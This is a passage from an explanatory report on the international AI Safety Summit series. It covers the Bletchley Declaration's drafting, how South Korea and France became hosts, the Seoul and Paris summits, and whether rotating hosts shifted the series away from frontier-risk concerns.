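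Britain did not try to write a binding rule. TechHQ's *To summit up* quotes Clifford as saying before the summit, "We're not making laws. We're not making treaties." He described the declaration to the committee as "the sense of the countries" and did not claim that it had legal effect.

A more serious criticism is that the qualifiers make it hard to show that a government has broken even its political promise. A government that does nothing about a frontier risk can say that action was not appropriate. Other countries could object with more confidence if a government stopped studying the risks or refused to continue the dialogue, because the promises to research the risks and keep talking had no conditions.

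The argument for the weaker text is that the 28 countries and the EU would not all have backed a stricter one. Bennett's own examples support this, since Biden's order came from one government, the G7's code from a small group of allies and the AI Act from the EU alone. Gill thought Britain had little chance of leading the development of a regime that included both the United States and China. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* thought the number and importance of the countries "very good" and hoped that agreements "with teeth" would follow.

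No government is known to have proposed a stricter text, so nobody can check this defence directly. It is persuasive on why the declaration created no institution, because the United States was building its own and Britain would not have shared sensitive tests with China. It is less persuasive on why the text has no commitment to legislate, because the British government did not want an AI bill itself and would probably have objected before China or the United States had to.

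The defence is weakest for open models. A sentence noting their risks and benefits would have committed no one to anything, and the same governments accepted many similar sentences about AI in general. Either the dispute was sharper than Clifford indicated in his brief remarks, or the drafters had too little time to find wording for it.

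## How South Korea and France became the next hosts

The Bletchley Declaration briefly mentioned future AI Safety Summits and ended with "We look forward to meeting again in 2024", but it did not name a host. Britain announced the hosts on the summit's opening day. South Korea would co-host a small online meeting within six months, and France would host the next full summit in a year.

### Why Britain wanted successors in place

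Britain was planning follow-up meetings well before the declaration was final. In October a person familiar with the discussions told Milligan and Deutsch that Britain wanted governments to meet every six months to review progress on the risks and opportunities of AI. That is frequent by diplomatic standards, since the leaders of the G7 and the G20 normally meet once a year. The six-month schedule follows from Clifford's forecast that companies would release much more powerful models in 2024. With annual meetings, governments might have discussed a generation of models only after the public was using it.

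A week after the summit, Clifford counted "two more summits" among its main results, though he admitted to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that this "may sound facetious". He described them as checkpoints after six and 12 months, where governments would ask whether they were living up to the declaration, where the science stood, and how well pre-release testing of models had worked. Only the like-minded countries had agreed to that testing, so he expected the later summits to follow up both the global declaration and the narrower agreement on testing.

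The meetings also set deadlines. Ministers had promised to produce the "State of the Science" report before the next summit, and Clifford expected it to inform the discussions there. Since the declaration created no secretariat or reporting duty, a fixed date was the main thing that would bring governments back to the subject. The technology news site UKTN saw the promise of more summits as a sign that Bletchley was "more preamble than problem solver".

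Sunak may also have had a domestic reason. He had to face an election by January 2025 and was far behind in the polls, and a summit series with hosts abroad would depend less on his staying in office. No official has given this as a reason. He lost power in July 2024, between the Korean and French summits.

### What the announcement shows about timing

Michelle Donelan named both hosts in her opening remarks on 1 November. The Korea Times published *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023), a Reuters story, at 8:24 p.m. that day in Seoul, or 11:24 a.m. at Bletchley. The UK Government press release included prepared statements from the South Korean and French governments. Both must therefore have agreed to host before the delegates began their discussions.

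Fox News reported instead that leaders agreed on a follow-up summit in side talks at Bletchley. Most of the leaders took part only on 2 November, the day after Donelan announced the hosts, so they cannot have chosen the hosts then. They may have discussed details such as the date, which France had not yet set.

No source found so far says when Britain first approached either government, what it offered them, or whether any other country wanted the role. The public record only narrows the period. Milligan and Deutsch reported the six-month plan on 19 October without naming a host, and the Council of the EU had a "final version" of the declaration on 25 October. Britain may still have been looking for hosts then, which would explain why the declaration's last sentence gives only a year. It is at least as likely that Britain preferred to keep the choice out of a document that 28 countries had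 to approve, since any of them, including China, could have objected to a host.

The announced formats suited a tight timetable. Bletchley had been expensive and had taken Britain almost five months to prepare, so asking a new host to repeat it in six months would have been ambitious. An online meeting was much easier to arrange. Britain was also to co-host this first follow-up, so it would give up the chair only when France took over.

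### South Korea

South Korea had been promoting its own ideas about digital rules for more than a year. President Yoon Suk Yeol proposed new norms for digital technology in New York in September 2022 and again in Paris in June 2023, and his government published a Digital Bill of Rights in September 2023, according to Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*. On the day of Donelan's announcement, Yoon's office said he would join the summit by video. He was expected to call for worldwide coordination on AI rules and a global organisation for AI (The Korea Times' *Yoon to attend global AI Safety Summit by videoconference* (2023)).

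These plans gave both Yoon and Britain a reason to want South Korea as a co-host. South Korea was also one of the like-minded countries in the testing agreement, had large technology companies, and was outside both the G7 and the European Union. It is unclear whether South Korea volunteered or Britain invited it. In the British press release, the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said only that he was "delighted" to co-host.

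Lee told reporters in Seoul on 7 November that South Korea's video conference would review what governments had done since Bletchley and discuss the agenda for "the second summit" in France, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*. South Korea did not yet count its own meeting as the second summit.

Korean officials nevertheless saw an immediate benefit. In *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the science ministry reports that Lee gave opening and closing statements at the ministers' meeting because his country would co-host the next summit. It says many countries then asked for meetings and hoped South Korea would add new subjects to the agenda. Lee used the opportunity to promote low-power AI chips, which would reduce AI's energy use and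 which Korean companies had an interest in selling.

The delegation told its partners that South Korea favoured minimal regulation, so as not to hold back the industry. It also asked for support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo, which lost to Riyadh later that month. The ministry was describing its own success, but its account does show how much other business a government can do once it is the next host. Nothing in the account suggests that Britain traded help with the Expo for help with the summit.

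### France

On 1 November, a spokesperson for the French presidency said France was "ready to participate in this long-term collective effort" and would be happy to host. The wording is consistent with either France having offered to host or Britain having asked it to.

Anne Bouverot, whom President Macron later appointed to prepare the Paris summit, told the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024) in July, "We France volunteered." In the same answer, she partly attributed the decision to a report on French AI policy that she had co-chaired and delivered to Macron in March 2024, but Donelan had named France as a host four months earlier.

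In February 2025 Bouverot told French deputies that Macron had decided more than a year earlier, after the Bletchley summit, to organise the French one (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025)). That timing is also imprecise, because the announcement came on Bletchley's first morning. Bouverot became envoy only in early 2024, so she was probably repeating what colleagues had told her. She told the podcast that France had volunteered, and the deputies that the decision was Macron's. The statement of 1 November came from Macron's office, which is consistent with the decision being his. No British official has publicly confirmed that France volunteered.

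Jean-Noël Barrot, the French minister for digital affairs, called it "natural" for France to host the second edition of the summit and described his country as a European leader in AI, Fox News reports. Bruno Le Maire, the finance minister, wanted Europe to take full advantage of the technology but accepted that some uses posed security risks requiring international cooperation. His office added that France would stay in line with the EU's strategy.

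CSIS explained why hosting appealed to France, which had until then influenced AI governance mainly through the EU and the G7. France now had Mistral, which had raised $113 million within a month of its founding, and a national strategy that backed domestic AI companies with public money. Bouverot later told the deputies that the summit had "un objectif économique clair" (a clear economic aim), which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI.

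Britain got a host with a large diplomatic service and a reason to make the event big. As Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* notes, France would also be the first EU member state to host, when the AI Act was making the Union an important source of rules. The disadvantage, visible from the start, was that France was unlikely to run a summit mainly about risks, because its most promising AI company published its models openly and its ministers talked about growth.

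### Seoul, May 2024

The meeting in South Korea was larger than first described. Leaders met online on 21 May, with Sunak and Yoon as co-chairs, but ministers also met in person in Seoul the next day, as the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* had announced in April. The hosts called it the AI Seoul Summit, leaving "Safety" out of the name. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists safety, innovation and inclusivity as its priorities.

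Korean officials presented the wider agenda as their contribution. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security, told reporters that participants would discuss AI's risks and benefits "in a balanced manner" (The Korea Times (2024)). Yoon opened the leaders' session by recalling that Bletchley had dealt with safety, and said he was glad to host a summit that would go further (Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*).

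Governments issued texts at two levels in Seoul, as they had at Bletchley. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The table lists both alongside the texts from the summits before and after.

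| Text | Who joined | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 60 participants, by Torchio's count | Yes | No | No |

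The same ten countries, the G7 plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea, backed both the testing statement at Bletchley and the leaders' declaration in Seoul. An annex to the declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), refers back to the testing statement. At the leaders' level, the Korean summit directly continued the British one, with no additional countries.

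Daum reports that Yoon's office confirmed the hosts had invited China to the ministers' session but not to the leaders', which explains its absence from the leaders' text. Its absence from the ministerial statement is harder to explain, because China could presumably have joined. Clifford had told the committee in November that he expected China to take part in the Korean summit, but that a lot of diplomatic work had to be done first. Brazil and Ireland, which had also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, did not join the ministerial statement either, while Mexico and New Zealand joined as newcomers. No public account explains China's decision, which may not be significant given that two friendlier countries also stayed out.

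This gives some support to Clifford's later doubt that China would have accepted the Bletchley text in May 2024, though the comparison is inexact because the Seoul statement was a different and longer document. The Chinese company Zhipu did join 15 others in promising to assess and manage the risks of their most advanced models.

As a halfway check, the Seoul summit achieved more than Britain and South Korea had promised. The interim science report was ready, companies made new commitments, and the like-minded countries agreed to cooperate on safety research. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* concludes that the event kept up the momentum from Bletchley.

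### Paris and Delhi

France held its summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, 15 months after Bletchley. Seoul was therefore the only summit in 2024, and the six-month gap between Bletchley and Seoul was not repeated.

Bouverot's team called the French summit the AI Action Summit. She told the Washington AI Network that the word "safety" tended to focus people on risks and keep them from "being on the front foot". After two summits, she said, governments had to show they were "not just meeting to meet". She wanted to review companies' existing voluntary commitments rather than seek new ones, and preferred concrete projects to help people in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia use AI. She asked what a summit about frontier models would mean for ordinary citizens, who might care more about detecting cancer or improving schools.

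The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. The agenda did not mention the risk of people losing control of AI, one of the two risks that Britain had called the first summit to address. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* describes the aim as establishing "scientific foundations, solutions and standards for more sustainable AI".

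The economic side of the summit was prominent. President Macron's speech closing the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), addressed entrepreneurs and investors as well as ministers and heads of state. France announced $112 billion of investment in AI at the summit, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an article from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank.

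Sixty participants, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. JD Vance, the American Vice-President, warned in his Paris speech against excessive regulation. Mando Rachovitsa, writing for Opinio Juris, sees Britain's refusal as part of a turn away from AI safety and towards the priorities of the new American administration, and is sceptical of treating it as a defence of safety.

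Both explanations may be partly right. The Paris statement was weak on the extreme risks that Britain had put first at Bletchley, so objecting on security grounds was consistent with Britain's earlier policy. But only days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work, which a government that mainly regretted the loss of a broad safety agenda would not have done.

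India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. India was the first developing country to chair a meeting in the series. Wikipedia lists Switzerland as the 2027 host, with the summit in Geneva. The interval between meetings has grown from six months to about a year.

### Did rotation cost the series its subject?

Critics of the Paris summit can argue that Britain gave away control and got nothing in return. The declaration set no agenda for later summits and gave no other country a right to object if a host changed the focus. CSIS wrote in 2023 that South Korea and France would be as free as Britain to shape an agenda around their own national goals. In July 2024, seven months before the Paris summit, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that France had already given less priority to misuse and loss of control to promote its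 own vision of AI governance. RUSI called the result "a setback for global AI risk management".

This criticism is persuasive because Bletchley's narrow focus had a purpose. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* points out that Bletchley complemented other bodies' work on the wider effects of AI. When the series moved to those same subjects, it became another general meeting, and governments lost their only high-level one on extreme risk.

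But the agenda first widened while Britain was still co-host. Its own website listed innovation and inclusivity beside safety in 2024, so either it agreed with South Korea or it accepted the change to secure a partner. Britain's priorities then changed further in 2025, and US priorities changed too. If Britain had chaired every summit, they might have stayed focused on security, but they probably would not have kept the full range of concerns in the Bletchley text.

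Supporters of rotation can point out that the summits have continued. Each one needs a government willing to pay for it, and governments are more willing when they can use the event for their own purposes. France and India might not have agreed to host if they had been held to a fixed British agenda. Cuéllar gave South Korea and France credit for agreeing to host because further meetings would strengthen ties between ministers, companies and researchers, many of whom had met for the first time at Bletchley. Rachovitsa writes that participants value the flexibility and informality of the series.

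Rotating the host widened the membership. The Paris text had about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, and India's turn as host answered the complaint that a few rich countries were running the discussion. But the United Kingdom, the founding host, and the United States, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign the Paris text. For an agreement about frontier AI, thirty more signatures do not make up for the absence of the United States. The new administration in Washington might well have refused a text from any host, so its absence is not clearly a result of rotation.

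Britain kept more control over the science report than over the summits. Its technology department provided the secretariat, and Yoshua Bengio remained the report's chair. The full report appeared in January 2025, weeks before the Paris summit, with contributions from 100 experts and an advisory panel that included nominees from Britain, China and the United States. It still treated loss of control as a risk to study. Because the report had a permanent chair and staff, it could keep covering that subject even when the French host left it off the summit agenda. Britain could have tried to keep frontier risks on the summit agendas in a similar way, for instance by asking each host to reserve a session for them, but there is no public sign that it did.
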